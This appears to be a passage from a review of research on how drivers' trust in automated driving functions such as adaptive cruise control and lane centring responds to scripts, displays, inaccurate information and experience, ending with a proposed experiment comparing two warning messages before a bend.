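Once people knew the limits, they trusted the two cars about equally, even though one handled 20% of the hazards and the other 80%. Trust differed by 21.8 points before the script and by only 5.1 afterwards. Dividing these gaps by the 60-point difference in capability, as in the differentiation ratio, gives 0.36 before the script and 0.09 after. The comparison is rough because different people rated each car, and the narrowing of the gap was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

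Khastgir and colleagues suggest that the higher, more uniform ratings may reflect better calibration. This seems doubtful, because a well-calibrated person should trust a car that handles one hazard in five much less than one that handles four in five.

The wording of the question may explain the result. The researchers told participants that trusting the system meant believing it would do what it was supposed to do "as advertised to you". A car that fails in fog, as the script said it would, still performs as advertised, so the rating may reflect the accuracy of the description as well as the car's capability. The researchers also asked about "trust with the system", meaning awareness of its limits and the ability to work around them. The script did not significantly raise this second kind of trust, which is closer to what a supervising driver needs.

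Crashes complicate the comparison too. All 21 people in the low-capability car crashed on their first ride, so they gave their first trust rating right after a crash. Only eight crashed on the second ride, which could have raised trust regardless of the script. The second rides also lasted longer because fewer ended in a crash, so there was more time for unnecessary stops.

A control group of 15 heard no script, and their trust did not change significantly between rides. But they switched between the low- and high-capability cars, so their results don't show how trust changes when people ride in the same car twice.

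The script seems to have raised trust in the automation as a whole, with mixed effects on reliance. In the low-capability car, people said they trusted the automation more, but they also stopped it unnecessarily more often. The hazards came from several functions, including braking, object detection and path planning, but participants did not rate their trust in each one separately. Separate ratings would have shown whether the script about the camera affected trust only in the functions that depend on the camera.

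### What the car detects and what it will do

A display can give drivers information at the moment they need it. Kim tested four displays with 22 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Other vehicles merged from slip roads, leaving a gap of 5 or 25 metres, and the automation braked gently, braked hard or changed lanes. Each driver made five drives in random order, one with each display and one with no added display, and each drive had eight merges. All four displays showed the surrounding traffic from above and a message that the car had detected a merging vehicle. Two also gave the car's next action, with the words "we are slowing down" or "we are changing lane". Two gave their messages aloud as well as on the screen. The information came four seconds before the merge.

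Trust was highest with the display that gave both kinds of information in both forms. Kim reports that trust was significantly higher with this display than with the two that announced only the merging vehicle (p = 0.029 and 0.025). But the chapter sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for such comparisons, so neither difference would be significant unless the reported p-values are already corrected.

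The drivers' behaviour hardly changed. Almost the same number of drivers braked with each display as without one. They used the brake at least once in 58 of the 110 drives, always when a vehicle merged 5 metres ahead and the automation braked hard. Eight people braked in all five drives and eight never did.

So the fullest display may have raised trust in the automation as a whole without changing reliance. Kim asked drivers for one trust rating of "the driving automation", although "we are slowing down" concerns speed and "we are changing lane" mainly concerns steering. Separate ratings for speed and steering would have shown whether drivers connected each message with the right function. Drivers also couldn't take over by steering, because Kim had switched that option off to keep the conditions equal.

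Higher trust looks like an improvement in this experiment because the automation never failed. A useful display must also lower trust when the car is about to drive badly, which the experiment could not test. The car's driving affected trust far more than the display did. The size of the merging gap had an effect on trust of 0.81, compared with 0.20 for the choice of display.

In a preliminary experiment, each driver saw only one display. All four displays were better than none, but there were no significant differences between them. This design is closer to real life, where drivers rarely compare five versions of a dashboard.

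Showing what the car has detected could also mislead drivers. Kim describes a road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers were reassured when the display showed a vehicle that the car had detected, because they expected the car to respond to it. But a car can detect a vehicle without responding to it. If the display showed an icon for a stationary vehicle that the car's ACC would not brake for, the driver might relax when they needed to brake.

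*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites earlier research suggesting that trust may fall when people see how uncertain a system is. If so, a single certainty bar for the whole car would lower trust in ACC whenever certainty about the steering was low. Drivers would need a separate bar for each function and time to read them.

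Drivers would also need to know which functions are on, and Volvo's drivers often missed the small symbol showing that the steering had stopped. Kim suggests that when a car with higher automation asks the driver to take over, all of its automated features should switch off. The driver would then never have to work out what was still running. But drivers would lose a working speed control whenever the steering needed help, and would have fewer chances to see the functions operate separately.

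### When the information is wrong

Taylor and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the information affects drivers. Thirty people used a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot that told them about events on the road and asked them to take over when necessary. Everything the robot said was correct for half the participants, while for the rest, one in three pieces of information about certain events was wrong.

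Drivers who got accurate information took over in 1.54 seconds on average, compared with 2.45 seconds for the others. At 70 mph, a car travels about 28 metres in the extra time. The accurately informed drivers also obeyed more of the requests during their second drive, when the robot gave only brief information and drivers had to ask for explanations. On the first drive, when the robot explained everything at once, the two groups did not differ significantly.

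The difference in how often drivers obeyed requests is weak evidence about explanations. Everyone heard the full explanations first, so by the second drive the group with inaccurate information had already heard many mistakes. Drivers also ignored only nine of the 240 requests.

A driver who obeys a request to take over trusts the message and stops relying on the automation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of trust in the robot than of trust in the car's steering or braking. A driver who stops believing the messages may let the automation run for longer than they should.

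Function-specific information is more prone to this problem because a detailed message can be wrong in more ways. If the problem is in the speed control, a warning about the steering is false, but a warning about "the automation" is still true. Gauer, who tested display concepts in real driving for a dissertation, also found that display errors can stop trust from growing.

### Ten drives with ACC

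In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) tracked drivers' trust as they gained experience. The 15 drivers mentioned earlier first read about ACC in the owner's manual, then all drove the same route. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, when each had driven 185 km in about 3.5 hours.

Their trust followed the power law of learning, in which each repetition adds less than the one before. For example, if trust after drive *n* were 80 − 30/*n* (an invented formula), it would be 50 after the first drive, 65 after the second, 74 after the fifth and 77 after the tenth.

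Drivers' trust can settle long before they have any real evidence about rare limits. Suppose ACC has a limit that matters once every 5,000 km on average. Over ten drives of 37 km, or 370 km in total, a driver has about a 7% chance of meeting it. Among 15 drivers, we would expect about one to do so.

Meeting no failures is also weak evidence that ACC is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one approach in 1,000, a driver would need about 3,000 consecutive approaches without a failure, which would take about 300 hours at ten approaches an hour. If the vehicles ahead had all been moving, the driver would still have learned little about how ACC responds to stationary ones.

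Drivers tend to forget the limits they never encounter, and they did so both in the simulator and on the road. This is hard to prevent because drivers can't learn from driving alone which warnings to forget. The group that had read about imaginary problems was right to stop worrying about them, but a driver who has read about a real but rare limit also sees nothing happen.

Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits periodically. Timing each reminder to the conditions in which the limit applies would probably help. For example, Ford's ACC does not slow down for stationary vehicles above a certain speed, so the driver could see a reminder of this on reaching that speed, instead of a general notice when starting the car.

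In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control (ACC). They found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust.

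Time alone doesn't guarantee well-calibrated trust either. In the ten-day simulator study by Kazi and colleagues, drivers' trust in ACC didn't match its reliability. The AAA Foundation's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) covers the first six months of owning a car with ACC, but it is about drivers' understanding, not their trust. Kim cites 2022 research by Carney and colleagues in which training improved people's understanding of ACC's limits more than exposure alone did.

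In the road study, experience with ACC increased drivers' trust in it. The drivers rated only ACC, so the results don't show whether they were learning about that function or becoming comfortable with automation in general.

### Two messages before a bend

Imagine a car approaching a tight bend with both ACC and lane centring on. The steering may not cope, but the speed control will. The driver could get one of two messages:

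- "Assistance limited."
- "Steering may not hold this bend; speed control is unaffected."

The invented scores below, all out of 100, show how each message might affect a driver's trust.

| | Lane centring | ACC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability in this bend | 60 | 95 |
| Trust before any message | 80 | 85 |
| Trust after "assistance limited" | 65 | 70 |
| Trust after the message about steering | 60 | 83 |

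The message "Assistance limited" lowers trust in both functions by 15 points, so spillover is 1. The gap between the functions stays at 5 points when it should be 35, so the differentiation ratio is 0.14. The driver is more cautious but no better at telling the functions apart, and may switch off ACC unnecessarily.

After the message about steering, trust in lane centring falls by 20 points and trust in ACC by two. Spillover is 0.1, and the differentiation ratio rises to 0.66. The driver also knows to hold the wheel and leave the speed control on. Real drivers may not adjust their trust so precisely. Students who knew each drone's accuracy rate still trusted the good drones too little.

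The longer message would also require the car to detect the bend about 100 metres earlier. At a normal speaking pace, its ten words take about four seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 125 metres. "Assistance limited" takes less than one second, in which the car travels about 25 metres.

A message such as "speed control is unaffected" also has to be true. If the steering is working poorly because the sun has blinded a camera that ACC also uses, that message is dangerous and the vague one is better. Even a true message could make drivers trust ACC too much. They might take "unaffected" to mean that ACC will brake for a queue of stationary cars just beyond a bend.

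An experiment could separate these effects by comparing four groups of drivers, who would get either no message, "assistance limited", only the words about the steering, or the full message. The group that got only the steering words would show whether naming the function is enough without the reassurance about speed control. With about 64 drivers per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. Drivers would rate each function separately before and after the bends, and the simulator would record steering, braking and which functions they switched off.

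The full message would be justified only if drivers who heard it took hold of the wheel at least as early, and stayed in their lane at least as often, as drivers who heard "assistance limited". Their trust in lane centring should fall before such a bend and recover on the next straight, while their trust in ACC and use of it stay roughly the same. If a stationary vehicle appears beyond the bend, they should brake as early as drivers who were not told that speed control was unaffected. Some drives should also include a real camera fault and a warning about both functions, to check that drivers can still lower their trust in both when necessary.

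If the full message improved only the ratings, and drivers left their lane just as often with either message, "assistance limited" would be the better choice because it gives them three more seconds to act.
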